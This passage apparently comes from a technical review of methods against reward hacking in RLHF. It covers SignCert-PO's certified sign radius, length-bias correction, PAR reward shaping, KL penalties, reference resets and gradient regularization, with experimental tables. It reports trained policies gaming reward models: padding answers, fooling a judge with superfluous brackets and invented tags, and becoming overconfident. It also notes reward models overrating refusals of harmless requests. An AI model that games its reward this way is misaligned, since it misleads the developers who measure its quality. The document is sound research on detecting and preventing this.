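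η · A · ‖∇log π(y|x)‖²

Neither η nor the squared length can be negative, so the sign of A decides whether the answer becomes more or less likely.

Wrong signs should be most common among answers that score close to their group's mean. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) gives a formula for scores with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation σ. In a group of G answers, an answer whose true advantage is A* gets the right sign with probability

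Φ( |A*| / (σ√(1 − 1/G)) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With eight answers, the probability is 86% if the true advantage equals σ but only 61% if it is a quarter of σ. Fortunately, errors this close to the mean do little damage one at a time, because a small advantage barely moves the policy. An error that makes a bad answer look excellent is rarer and much more harmful.

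The argument about signs treats each answer in isolation, but answers also affect each other, since one network produces them all. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse a simple policy in which every answer y has a fixed vector φ(y) and a logit, a number that determines its probability relative to the other answers. During training, the logit changes at the rate

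π(y)·A(y)·‖φ(y)‖² + Σ π(z)·A(z)·φ(z)·φ(y)

where the sum runs over all other answers z. The part before the sum has the same sign as y's own advantage. The sum can outweigh it when answers similar to y have advantages of the opposite sign.

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, observed this on mathematics problems. They applied single GRPO updates to models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Some correct answers became less likely even though every advantage had the right sign. The incorrect answers in those groups were often nearly correct, so making them less likely also made the steps they shared with the correct answers less likely. Ignoring all negative advantages did not solve the problem, because it lowered average performance by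 1.3%.

Giving a reward the wrong sign can even improve training. In one of Shang and colleagues' simulations, the best answer had a true reward of 1, a mediocre answer 0.8 and all others −1, and the initial policy was much more likely to write the mediocre answer than the best one. Training on the true rewards made the policy concentrate first on the mediocre answer and stall there. When the researchers wrongly scored the mediocre answer −1, the policy moved directly to the best answer. Getting more signs right is still a reasonable aim for a remedy, but it doesn't guarantee a better policy.

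### How far the head must move to flip a sign

Let h be an answer's feature vector and h̄ the mean feature vector of its group, so that A = w·(h − h̄). If the reward head changes from w to w + δ, the advantage becomes

A(w + δ) = A(w) + δ·(h − h̄)

A change of a given length has the greatest effect when it points along h − h̄ or directly against it. It then moves the advantage by ‖δ‖·‖h − h̄‖. The shortest change that brings the advantage to zero therefore has the length

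Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

Ono and colleagues call Δ the certified sign-preservation radius. Any head less than Δ away from w gives the answer an advantage of the same sign as w does. The idea comes from randomized smoothing, a technique for guaranteeing that small changes to an input cannot alter a classifier's decision. Here the guarantee covers small changes to the head, and the decision is the sign of the advantage.

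The formula makes Δ small when the advantage is small or when the answer's features lie far from the group's mean. These two quantities are linked, however. Since A is itself the product of w and h − h̄, the radius also equals

Δ = ‖w‖ · |cos α|

where α is the angle between the head and the answer's deviation from the mean. Doubling the deviation doubles the advantage too and leaves Δ unchanged. The radius is small when an answer differs from its group mainly in ways to which the head gives little weight.

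In an example with two features and head weights of (1, 0.1), an answer that deviates from the mean by (1, 0) has an advantage of 1 and a radius of 1. An answer that deviates by (0, 12) has a higher advantage, 1.2, but a radius of only 0.1. Its advantage comes from an extreme amount of the second feature, which has a small weight, and lowering that weight from 0.1 to just below zero would make the advantage negative.

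A more complete calculation would let every parameter of the reward model change, not only the head. The radius is then approximately |A| / ‖∇A‖, where ∇A is the gradient of the advantage with respect to all the parameters. This requires a separate gradient for every answer, and Ono and colleagues ran out of memory even with fairly small reward models. They also prove that the full radius is never larger than the one for the head alone. A change smaller than the head's radius may therefore still flip the advantage's sign if it is spread over the whole network.

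### From the radius to a weight

SignCert-PO treats every head within a distance ε of w as possibly correct. This uncertainty set is a ball, whereas AdvPO's is an ellipsoid shaped by the preference data. If an answer's advantage is positive, the method replaces it with the lowest advantage that any head in the ball would give. If it is negative, the method uses the highest. Both cases lead to the same formula:

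Ã = (1 − ε/Δ) · A

The advantage moves towards zero by ε·‖h − h̄‖, and past zero if that amount is greater than |A|. The rest of the GRPO update stays the same, so setting ε = 0 gives ordinary GRPO.

The table applies the formula with ε = 0.3 to four answers from different groups.

| Answer | Advantage A | Deviation ‖h − h̄‖ | Radius Δ | Weight 1 − ε/Δ | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good and typical | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
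| High-scoring outlier | 1.2 | 6 | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| Clearly poor | −0.9 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.45 |
| Slightly below average | −0.1 | 2 | 0.05 | −5 | 0.5 |

Ordinary GRPO would reinforce the outlier more than twice as strongly as the good, typical answer. SignCert-PO still reinforces the typical answer, though less than GRPO would, and suppresses the outlier.

The method can reverse the sign of an answer's advantage, although Ono and colleagues describe it as down-weighting unreliable answers. The answer in the last row scored just below average, but training now reinforces it more strongly than the good, typical one. If its advantage had been +0.1, the new advantage would have been −0.5. Because the weights can become negative and have no lower limit, training pushes answers close to the mean in the opposite direction from their original advantage, sometimes strongly.

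Nobody knows how wrong a reward head is, so Ono and colleagues set ε from the data. At each training step, they compute the radius Δ for every answer in the batch and set ε to a chosen quantile q of these values. With q = 0.4, Δ is smaller than ε for 40% of the answers, and training reverses the direction of their updates. An advantage of this rule is that it doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, since multiplying every score by ten also multiplies Δ and ε by ten and leaves the weights unchanged. But the rule reverses the updates for the same share of answers whether the reward model is excellent or poor.

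The worst case is a very demanding standard. In a space of 2,048 features, a random change of length 0.3 to the head would typically alter the outlier's advantage by about 0.04, while the worst change of that length alters it by 1.8. If reward-model errors were random, the sign of the outlier's advantage would almost certainly be right. The argument for pessimism is that the errors the policy encounters aren't random, because training pushes the policy toward answers that the reward model overrates. Ono and colleagues show that averaging each advantage over a normal distribution of heads centred on w just gives ordinary GRPO, so averaging can't replace the worst case.

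### Why the answers cannot share one worst case

AdvPO uses a single worst-case reward head for all answers, which Zhang and colleagues argue is less pessimistic than penalising each answer separately. Ono and colleagues agree that using a separate worst case for each answer is more conservative, but they find that a shared one does not work well with GRPO.

One way to share it is to maximise the policy's average score under the least favourable head in the ball. That objective equals

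E[ r(x, y) ] − ε · ‖ E[ h(x, y) ] ‖

The penalty depends only on the policy's mean feature vector, so it pushes every answer according to a single direction in feature space, regardless of whether the sign of that answer's advantage is fragile.

The alternative is to apply the worst case to the group's advantages instead of its scores, but these always add up to zero. For any head w′,

w′·(h₁ − h̄) + … + w′·(h_k − h̄) = w′·(h₁ + … + h_k − k·h̄) = 0

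Four answers with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 have advantages of 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. A different head might change these to −1, 2, 0.5 and −1.5, which would reverse two of the signs, but the sum would still be zero. Because the sum is the same for every head, minimising it over heads gives the policy no training signal. AdvPO avoids this by comparing the policy's answers with reference answers from outside the group.

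A compromise would add up the positive and negative advantages separately and find a shared worst case for each sum. Ono and colleagues consider this less conservative than their own method, but it would make each answer's weight depend on the other answers in the group, and they leave it to future work. Their method instead picks the worst head for each answer separately, which keeps the calculation simple but assumes a combination of errors that no single head could produce.

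SignCert-PO cannot treat one answer as reliable and the other as fragile when a prompt has only two answers. Their deviations are equal and opposite, so both answers have the same radius and the same worst head, and the method can only weaken or reverse the comparison as a whole. Larger groups allow it to make the distinction, and the main experiments used groups of eight.

Ono and colleagues also compared shared and separate worst cases in a toy problem with eight possible answers and six features. The proxy and the true reward model both gave three of the features a weight of 1. The other three had a weight of 0.4 in the proxy and −0.1 in the true model. Two answers used only these disputed features, in amounts large enough to get the highest proxy scores. Ordinary GRPO converged on those two answers, and the true reward collapsed. The shared penalty helped only somewhat, even at the best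 of 20 strengths, and SignCert-PO achieved the highest true reward. But the problem suits SignCert-PO well, because the faulty features have low weights in the proxy. If the proxy had weighted them more heavily than the others, the faulty answers would have had larger radii instead of smaller ones.

### Whether a small radius identifies an unreliable score

Ono and colleagues tested the radius in a language model by having a Pythia 1B policy write eight summaries for each of 500 Reddit posts. They disturbed the reward model in ways that the derivation does not cover. One test added random noise to all of its parameters, at about 10% of the size of each block of weights. Another added noise to the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer. In both tests, they recorded how often each summary's advantage kept its sign.

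The rank correlation between Δ and this frequency was 0.72 for noise in the whole model and 0.67 for noise in the embeddings, where 1 would mean identical orderings. Answers with a larger radius were also more likely to have the same sign under the gold reward model, which is closer to what a developer wants to know. But these summaries came from the policy before reinforcement learning, so the test did not measure how well Δ works on the unusual answers that a policy produces once it starts to exploit the reward model.

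Some of this correlation is expected, since the advantage of an answer that scores far above or below its group's mean should keep its sign under almost any disturbance. To test whether the deviation ‖h − h̄‖ adds anything, Ono and colleagues sorted answers from training by weight and split them into deciles. The size of the advantage differed greatly between deciles, while the deviation was fairly similar. Most of the lowest-weighted answers therefore scored close to their group's mean, and relatively few were high-scoring outliers like the one in the example.

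They also trained policies with a simpler version of SignCert-PO that ignores the deviation and replaces Δ with |A| / ‖w‖. This version requires only the scores, because ‖w‖ is the same for every answer and cancels when ε is a quantile of the radii. On Reddit summaries with Pythia 1B, ordinary GRPO had a final win rate of 21.0%, the simpler version 54.3% and SignCert-PO 60.0%, each averaged over three runs. About 85% of the improvement over GRPO therefore came from the size of the advantage alone. Using the features added the remaining 6 points, which is more than the standard deviations of 2.0 and 2.5 points.

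These results complicate the usual explanation of why the method works. Ono and colleagues suggest that reward hacking often exploits outliers, such as wordy or formulaic answers that score well for spurious reasons. Outliers may still matter out of proportion to their number, since each has a large advantage. But an explanation of the results also has to account for the close calls, where an incorrect sign would have done little harm under ordinary GRPO.

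### Reward-model accuracy as the policy changes

During training, Ono and colleagues measured how often the proxy and gold models agreed on which of two answers from the current policy was better. Under ordinary GRPO, agreement fell towards chance level (50%) as the KL divergence from the reference policy grew. Under SignCert-PO, it stayed at around 60%. Agreement was also higher than under GRPO at the same KL divergence, so the method does more than keep the policy close to the reference policy.

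The effect on the answers depends on q and on how much preference data the reward model was trained on. The table shows final win rates on Reddit summaries with Pythia 1B. Only the first row is an average of three runs.

| Preference pairs | Ordinary GRPO | q = 0.1 | q = 0.2 | q = 0.25 | q = 0.3 | q = 0.4 | q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 116,000 | 21.0% | 20.3% | 30.1% | 42.8% | 49.8% | 60.0% | 53.4% |
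| 580,000 | 63.3% | 51.0% | 52.5% | 67.6% | 68.0% | 66.4% | 49.6% |
| 1.2 million | 55.3% | 66.8% | 73.4% | 70.1% | 71.3% | 77.9% | 67.4% |
| 2.3 million | 64.1% | 53.3% | 56.1% | 48.2% | 47.3% | 43.0% | 49.2% |

SignCert-PO gained the most with the least data, when ordinary GRPO suffered severe reward hacking. With 2.3 million pairs, every setting of SignCert-PO did worse than ordinary GRPO. Ono and colleagues attribute these weak results to the reward model overfitting after training on new pairs for the same prompts twenty times.

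SignCert-PO helped Qwen2.5 1.5B less. With the smallest amount of preference data, ordinary GRPO reached 66.9%, while SignCert-PO fell steadily from 66.0% at q = 0.1 to 53.6% at q = 0.5. With more data, both methods reached at least 90% at every setting, and SignCert-PO with the best value of q beat GRPO by 1 to 2 points.

Reward-model accuracy predicts these differences poorly. For Qwen2.5 1.5B with the smallest dataset, average accuracy over training rose from 65.8% under GRPO to 71.7% at q = 0.5, while the win rate dropped by 13 points. For Pythia 1B, q = 0.1 raised accuracy from 52.9% to 60.6% without improving the final win rate. A cautious policy can stay among answers that the reward model ranks accurately and still fail to find better ones.

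Much of the benefit for Pythia 1B came from avoiding a late collapse. Ordinary GRPO's average win rate peaked at 55.8% during training and then fell to 21.0%, while SignCert-PO's peaked at 62.1% and finished at 60.0%. Stopping ordinary training at its peak would therefore give a result only about 4 points below SignCert-PO's final one. Finding that peak requires some measure of true quality during training, although choosing q requires one too.

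Ono and colleagues combined SignCert-PO with a KL penalty, using a coefficient of 0.01 for Pythia 1B and 0.1 for Qwen2.5 1.5B. For Pythia 1B, they also tried the KL penalty without SignCert-PO, at coefficients up to 0.2. Stronger penalties kept the policy closer to the reference policy, but the gold score never rose as high as it did with SignCert-PO. The KL penalty discourages every departure from the reference policy, whether or not the reward model is reliable there, while SignCert-PO acts on individual answers and does not limit the policy's total distance from the reference.

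### Errors that the method cannot correct

SignCert-PO can detect scores that would change if the reward head were slightly different, but it can miss a spurious cue that the reward model learned firmly from its training data. Suppose the head gives a large weight to a feature that tracks length. A padded answer then differs from its group mostly in the direction of w, so its radius is close to the maximum, ‖w‖, and SignCert-PO gives it one of the highest weights in the batch.

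The ball also treats all directions in feature space as equally uncertain. With the preference data, a developer could replace it with an ellipsoid based on the curvature matrix H. Ono and colleagues show that the same derivation then gives a radius of

|A| / √( (h − h̄)ᵀ H⁻¹ (h − h̄) )

Without the preference data, SignCert-PO may discount a high score supported by thousands of comparisons as much as one supported by almost none. It also can't address errors in the layers before the reward model's head. If the model represents a wrong answer with nearly the same features as a right one, no change to the head will separate them.

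Correct signs can still reinforce bad answers, because an advantage only compares an answer with the rest of its group. If the correct scores for four failed answers are −1, −2, −4 and −5, their mean is −3, and GRPO reinforces the first two. *CoRPO* (2025) points out that this is common early in training and on difficult tasks, where most attempts fail. The reward model's scores are correct in such a case, so a large radius would only certify that the less bad failures should become more likely. The method also does not check the sizes of the advantages, so a mediocre answer that should get a small positive advantage may get a large one with a robust sign.

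SignCert-PO can penalize a good answer for being unusual. For example, seven replies to a question might give the same standard advice, while the eighth gives better advice in an unfamiliar format. Even if the reward model correctly scores the eighth reply highest, SignCert-PO may make it less likely if most of its difference from the others lies in features that the head barely weights. This matters most when a policy has just begun to produce a better kind of answer and rarely samples it. Win rates fall between q = 0.4 and q = 0.5 in three of the four rows of the table, which would fit this explanation. Ono and colleagues describe the choice of q as a trade-off between exploring new answers and relying on known ones.

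The exact formula requires a reward model with a linear head, and the developer must have access to both the head and the features. It also requires a training algorithm that gives each answer a single advantage. GRPO often divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which depends on the head, so the radius is then approximate. PPO gives each token its own advantage, so it also needs an approximation. For simpler algorithms that sample one answer and subtract a fixed baseline, the exact radius is |A| / ‖h‖. In this version, features shared by all answers to a prompt no longer cancel, so an unusual prompt can make the sign look fragile even when the answer is ordinary.

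## What can be done with the scores alone?

SignCert-PO and AdvPO both need the reward head and the features of every answer. A service that returns only a score provides neither, so its users can't use either method. They can still correct or limit the scores before using them in training, and they can restrict how training changes the policy.

### Subtracting the effect of length

Huang and colleagues assume that a score is the sum of two parts:

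r(x, y) = r*(x, y) + b(ℓ)

Here r* is the score that the reward model would give without its bias, ℓ is the answer's length, and b is a bonus that depends only on length. To estimate b, they look at how the average score changes with length across a batch of scored answers. Their simpler version averages the scores of answers with similar lengths. The main version uses local regression, which treats each answer in three steps:

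1. Take the answers closest to it in length, by default a third of the batch, and give the closest ones the most weight.
2. Fit a straight line to their scores and read off its value at the answer's own length.
3. Repeat the fit with less weight on answers whose scores lay far from the first result, so that a few outliers cannot distort it.

The corrected score is the original score minus the fitted value. Suppose 100-word answers in the batch score 1.0 on average and 300-word answers score 2.0. For one question, the reward model gives a 100-word answer 2.0 and a 300-word answer 2.6. The corrected scores are 1.0 and 0.6, so the shorter answer now ranks higher.

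The method needs enough answers of every length, and b has to change gradually. It also assumes that true quality is unrelated to length on average. A few hundred answers were enough in practice.

Huang and colleagues tested local regression on 33 reward models from 2024, using RewardBench. It raised the benchmark score by 2.93 points on average. Five models lost accuracy, but none by much more than a point. The highest average gain, 3.11 points, came from a variant that subtracts a fixed amount per character before applying the regression. In theory this penalty should make no difference, because the fitted line would include it and subtracting that line would cancel it. The extra 0.18 points therefore presumably come from implementation details.

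RewardBench is a favourable test for this correction. Choosing the shorter answer gets 60% of its pairs right, and about 90% in the subset of difficult chat questions, so any change that favours short answers tends to help. When Huang and colleagues multiplied the correction by a constant, the best value was 1.4, so the most accurate scores penalised length instead of ignoring it.

The corrected scores also helped in training. For each of about 60,000 prompts, Huang and colleagues took five existing answers from each of two language models. They used the corrected scores to pick the best and worst of each five, and trained the models on these pairs with DPO. With two reward models for each language model, the correction raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from about 41% to 51% for Llama 3 8B and from about 63% to 70% for Gemma 2 9B. A fixed penalty per character achieved much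 of this gain, but its strength has to suit the scale of each reward model's scores, whereas local regression adapts to the scale automatically.

### When length and quality go together

The regression measures how the average score changes with length, which includes any real difference in quality. In the example above, the average score rises by 1 point between 100 and 300 words. If the whole rise is bias, the shorter answer should lead by 0.4 after correction. If longer answers in the batch really are better by 0.7 points on average, only 0.3 points are bias, and the longer answer should lead by 0.3. The scores are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them which correction is right.

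*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) gives a real example of scores falling with answer length, although the scores came from a critic network, not a preference reward model. The average score fell from 0.88 for the shortest tenth of answers to 0.13 for those at the length limit, but accuracy also fell, from 0.92 to 0.14, so most of the trend reflected correctness. Answers became 35.2% shorter when training used the uncorrected score, 4.2% shorter with an intermediate correction for length, and 33.6% longer with the strongest correction.

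A developer who knows something about the prompts can choose to subtract only part of the trend. For example, if the prompts ask for brief answers, shorter answers may deserve higher scores. But the developer can't get that knowledge from the scores alone.

Another problem is that the regression pools answers to different prompts, whereas training mostly compares answers to the same prompt. Suppose a reward model gives two answers to an easy question 3 points each and two answers to a hard question 1 point each. The easy question's answers have 100 and 120 words, and the hard question's have 300 and 320. Length has no effect on the score within either question, but a line fitted through all four points falls by about 0.01 points per word. Subtracting this trend creates a length bias by giving the 120-word answer a lead of about 0.2 points over the 100-word one.

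Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested the method in *One Bias After Another* by having five reward models each choose the best of 64 answers. On AlpacaEval prompts, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 across all answers, as intended, but rose from 0.10 to 0.12 among answers to the same prompt. On school mathematics problems, it rose from 0.076 to 0.096, and the accuracy of the chosen answers fell from 62.1% to 61.2%. All five reward models ended up favouring longer answers to the same mathematics problem, as in the example with two problems. Removing a length direction from the features gave a higher accuracy of 62.8%, but requires access to them.

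These weaker results may partly reflect changes in reward models since 2024. Developers have curated preference data to remove length bias, and Fein and colleagues found that several recent reward models have the opposite bias. On mathematics problems, they were more likely to prefer a wrong answer to a correct one when the correct one was wordy. A fixed length penalty would make this bias worse. Local regression can correct bias in either direction, but it helps less when the bias is small.

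Even when a correction removes the bias it targets, the policy can exploit another one. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and subtracted up to 8 points per 100 tokens from the score. At the strongest penalty, answers averaged 170 tokens instead of 204. Accuracy on open factual questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Neither changed when they trained without the length penalty. One likely reason is that shorter answers leave out expressions of doubt, and reward models tend to prefer confident answers.

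Lamparth and colleagues prove that no measurement on a fixed set of test answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if it includes the true quality of every test answer. The same corrected reward model can improve one reference policy and damage another. They recommend optimising a policy against the corrected scores and then measuring the policy's quality and other properties, such as confidence and flattery. They reviewed 30 published works on reducing reward-model biases, and none reported all of this evidence.

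### Limiting what a high score is worth

Preference As Reward (PAR), the method that *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* proposes, does not try to identify which answers the reward model overrates. It limits how much any answer can gain from a very high score. The reference policy writes M answers to the same prompt, and the reward model gives them scores s₁, …, s_M. A new answer with score r then receives the reward

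[ σ(r − s₁) + … + σ(r − s_M) ] / M

Under the Bradley-Terry model, each term is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the new answer to that reference answer.

With a single reference answer that scores 1, a new answer that also scores 1 gets a reward of 0.50. A score of 3 gives 0.88, a score of 5 gives 0.98, and a score of 9 gives 0.9997. The first 2 points above the reference add 0.38 to the reward, while the 4 points between 5 and 9 add less than 0.02. A policy that already writes good answers therefore gains little from a trick that gets an extremely high score.

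The experiments behind PAR suggested this shape. During PPO training, the policy's win rate at first rose with the reward model's estimated preference probability, then fell sharply once this probability passed about 0.8. Very high scores also made it harder to train the additional network that PPO uses to predict scores. Comparing each answer with a reference answer matters because a reward model may score every answer to one prompt higher than every answer to another. PAR worked much worse without any reference answers, but one per prompt was enough.

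PAR always gives a higher reward to a higher score, so it never changes the order of answers to the same prompt. It therefore has no effect on best-of-n sampling, where length calibration can change which answer wins. In GRPO, however, PAR can change the sign of an advantage. Suppose four answers score 9, 2, 0 and −1, and the 9 is a mistake. The mean is 2.5, so training on the raw scores discourages the second answer. If the reference answer scores 0, PAR turns the scores into about 1.00, 0.88, 0.50 and 0.27. Their mean is 0.66, so training reinforces the second answer. It still reinforces the first answer too, because PAR limits the effect of the error without correcting it.

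*Reward Shaping* compared PAR with other methods by training Gemma 2 2B with PPO for one pass through the UltraFeedback prompts. DeepSeek-V3 then judged each policy's answers on AlpacaEval 2 against those of the supervised fine-tuned model. The table gives length-adjusted win rates at the end of training and at the checkpoint with the highest win rate on a separate set of test prompts.

| Method | End of training | Best checkpoint |
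|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Cutting off scores far from the running mean | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| Log-sigmoid of the score relative to strong reference scores | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| WARM | 60.7% | 70.0% |
| Rescaling between the lowest and highest scores so far | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |

By the end, ordinary PPO had ruined the policy, which answered a request for slides about chip design with a string of grand but unrelated words. PAR had the best final result, although it led simple rescaling by 3.8 points, less than the 5 points given in the abstract. When training continued for a second pass, PAR's win rate stayed high while those of WARM and rescaling fell. But PAR did not prevent reward hacking in every setting. With Llama 3 8B on HH-RLHF, its win rate began to fall towards the end of the first pass.

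PAR made little difference with GRPO. The version of GRPO in this experiment divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which already limits the effect of extreme scores. This normalization also cancels any linear rescaling, so the rescaling method in the table would have no effect with GRPO.

### Stopping early

PAR prevented a collapse but did not produce a better policy, since ordinary PPO's best checkpoint was about as good as PAR's. A developer could have done about as well by stopping ordinary training at the right moment.

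The reward-model score usually keeps rising after answer quality has begun to fall, so it can't be used to tell when the decline starts. In the PAR experiments, DeepSeek-V3 judged answers to up to 256 test prompts at each of ten checkpoints. Without such a judge, a developer could stop training at a fixed score or a fixed KL divergence from the reference policy. Several of the methods began to fail when the average score passed about 6, but this threshold applies only to the reward model used in those experiments. Finding the threshold for another reward model requires a trial run and some outside measure of quality.

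Early stopping also can only choose among the policies that training passes through. In the AlpacaFarm experiments from their gradient regularization study, Ackermann and colleagues stopped every run early based on its win rate. The final win rates of 3-billion-parameter policies still differed by 15 percentage points depending on how they restrained training.

### The KL penalty

A KL penalty discourages the policy from moving away from the reference policy during training. The result is very sensitive to the coefficient β, because the best policy under the penalty depends exponentially on the score divided by β. If the reward model overrates an answer by 1 point, the answer's odds against a correctly scored one grow by a factor of about 22,000 with β = 0.1, but only about 148 with β = 0.2. The penalty also limits real improvement, because the same factor applies if the answer really is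 1 point better.

The value of a KL penalty depends on how accurate the scores are. Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When a small language model judged the answers, the penalty raised the final accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy from 1.9% to 55.5%. When a program checked the answers, the penalty barely changed that policy's accuracy and lowered that of a 0.5-billion-parameter policy from 52.1% to 44.2%. They had not tuned the penalty's coefficient for these tasks, so a weaker penalty might have reduced accuracy less. The developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3, both released in 2025, left the penalty out, while those of Kimi K2 kept it.

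For learned reward models, the KL penalty is still a useful default, although more selective methods can do better. In the PAR experiments, raising the KL coefficient to 0.1 reduced reward hacking, but PAR had a higher win rate at a similar reward-model score. Ono and colleagues likewise found that no KL penalty they tried matched SignCert-PO for Pythia 1B.

### Moving the reference policy

A KL penalty becomes more restrictive as the policy improves, because it keeps pulling the policy back towards its starting point. Reference resets address this by periodically making the current policy the new reference. OCRM includes these resets, which seem to account for much of its improvement.

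In theory, resets should do no more than a weaker penalty. If training reaches the optimum in each stage, the first stage gives a policy proportional to π₀ · exp(r/β). The second starts from that policy and multiplies it by exp(r/β) again. After k stages the policy is proportional to

π₀(y|x) · exp( k · r(x, y)/β )

which is also the optimum for a single stage with the coefficient β/k.

Ackermann and colleagues compared the two approaches on Reddit summaries. One run used a coefficient of 0.3 and reset the reference every 200 steps, and the other used 0.06 with no resets. At the point where the theory predicts the same policy for both runs, their reward-model scores were roughly similar, but the run with resets had a clearly higher gold score. No fixed coefficient without resets did as well. Lowering the coefficient in stages while keeping the original reference helped, but less than resetting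 did.

They argue that real training does not jump straight to the optimum, so the path it takes matters. After each reset, the score rose quickly, and the policy's gradient became small only once the score had levelled off. At the same time, the reward model became more accurate on the policy's current answers, as measured by its Bradley-Terry loss on pairs labelled by the gold model. The next stage could therefore start from a region where the scores were more reliable. Longer stages worked better, which fits this account, but they made training slower.

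Resets do not help everywhere. On AlpacaFarm's chatbot prompts, they did slightly better than an ordinary KL penalty for one model size and worse for two. They also stop tying the policy to the original reference policy, so small changes for the worse can add up over several stages.

### Why a small gradient might mean a more accurate score

Gradient regularization is meant to directly produce the effect that Ackermann and colleagues attribute to resets. It penalizes the squared length of the policy's gradient, which steers training towards flat maxima. Small changes to the policy's parameters barely alter the average score at a flat maximum but lower it considerably at a sharp one.

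The argument that scores tend to be accurate at flat maxima has two further steps. First, if small changes to the parameters barely affect the score, small changes to the answers should rarely affect it much either. Second, similar answers should have similar true quality, so if the reward model gives two nearly identical answers very different scores, at least one of those scores is probably wrong.

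Ackermann and colleagues express the second step as a bound. They assume that true quality changes by at most L for each unit of distance between two answers. Let P be the probability that two answers from the policy lie within a distance δ of each other and yet have reward-model scores more than K apart, where K is greater than Lδ. The reward model's Bradley-Terry loss on the policy's answers then exceeds the loss of the true reward by at least

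2 · ( σ(K) − σ(Lδ) )² · P

For example, suppose true quality can differ by at most 0.5 between such close answers, while the reward model's scores differ by more than 2 for 10% of all pairs. The excess loss is then at least 2 · (0.881 − 0.622)² · 0.1, or about 0.013. This is small next to the loss of 0.69 from guessing at random, but it is only a lower limit.

The proof assumes that a policy's answers are points in a continuous space, normally distributed around a mean, and that the reward model's scores vary smoothly over that space. Language models write sequences of separate tokens, and it is not obvious how to measure the distance between two texts. Ackermann and colleagues suggest a distance based on meaning. Even with such a distance, true quality may not change gradually, because changing one digit can make a correct solution to a mathematics problem wrong. They acknowledge this difficulty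 and rely on experiments to show that the method works for language models.

### How the update works

Computing the gradient of the squared gradient length exactly would require second derivatives. Gradient regularization estimates it from two ordinary gradients instead. With φ for the policy's parameters and a loss equal to minus the average score, each update has three steps:

1. Sample answers, score them and compute the gradient g₁ of the loss.
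2. Change the parameters to φ + εg₁, where ε is 0.001, and compute a second gradient g₂ from the same answers and scores.
3. Restore the original parameters and update them with g₁ + γ(g₂ − g₁)/ε instead of g₁.

The coefficient γ sets the penalty's strength. None of the steps uses the reward model's weights or features, because both gradients are of the policy.

Suppose there is only one parameter, the average score currently rises by 2 per unit increase in it, and γ is 0.1. Ordinary training takes a step proportional to 2. If the slope grows by 5 per unit increase in the parameter, the regularized step is proportional to 1, so training approaches the steep region more slowly. If the slope shrinks by 5 instead, the step is proportional to 3. In general, the method favours routes along which the gradient gets smaller.

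Strictly speaking, the policy with the changed parameters should generate new answers for the second gradient. In a test with Pythia 1B, reusing the old answers gave a win rate of 58.4% at the best setting of γ, compared with 53.0% for new ones. New answers probably did worse because they add random variation to the difference between the gradients, but each figure comes from a single run. Reuse also saves the computation needed to generate more answers.

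### Results with reward models and a model judge

In one set of experiments, Ackermann and colleagues used GPT-4.1 nano to label AlpacaFarm answers, trained reward models on these labels, and trained Qwen2.5 policies with GRPO. They also used GPT-4.1 nano to compare the policies' answers with reference answers. For each policy size, they tuned the KL penalty's strength both with and without resets. They tuned γ for the two smaller policies but used a single value for the largest.

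In a second set, the judge was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that saw the correct answer to each GSM8K problem and rated each solution from 1 to 5. The mathematics columns in the table give true accuracy on test problems, and the AlpacaFarm columns give win rates.

| Training | AlpacaFarm 0.5B | AlpacaFarm 1.5B | AlpacaFarm 3B | Mathematics 0.5B | Mathematics 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
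| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularization | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% | not tested | not tested |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Gradient regularization had the best result in every column, though its lead on AlpacaFarm was small for the two smaller policies. Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole procedure, including reward-model training, twice more for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy. Gradient regularization beat the KL penalty by 1.6 to 3.2 points in all three runs, but resets beat it by 42.4% to 40.2% in the run with the most accurate reward model. The larger lead for the 3-billion-parameter policy appears to come from a single run. Because GPT-4.1 nano supplied both the labels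 and the verdicts, the experiment could not reveal faults in that model's preferences.

In the mathematics experiments, policies trained without regularization learned to mislead the judge with superfluous brackets and invented formatting tags. The length of the gradient increased as this began, so developers who cannot measure true quality could treat a sudden rise as a warning of reward hacking. When a program checked the answers in place of the judge, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy reached 72.9% without regularization and 75.7% with it. Gradient regularization recovered most but not all of the accuracy lost to the judge's errors. The comparison with the KL penalty is less certain here, because Ackermann and colleagues took the strengths of both penalties from earlier experiments without tuning them for mathematics.

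Other measurements more directly support the proposed link with reward-model accuracy. On Reddit summaries, stronger gradient regularization lowered the reward model's Bradley-Terry loss on the policy's current answers. With strong enough gradient regularization, the loss fell below its starting value, which did not happen with a KL penalty or resets. The reward model had not changed, so the policy must have moved towards answers that the reward model could compare more accurately.

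### When a flat region is also wrong

The bound implies that sharp regions contain errors, but flat regions can contain them too. Suppose a reward model gives every polite refusal about the same high score, regardless of phrasing. Small changes to a refusal then barely change its score, so the region is flat, but every refusal of a harmless request in it is overrated. Gradient regularization would not keep the policy out of this region and might even push the policy toward it.

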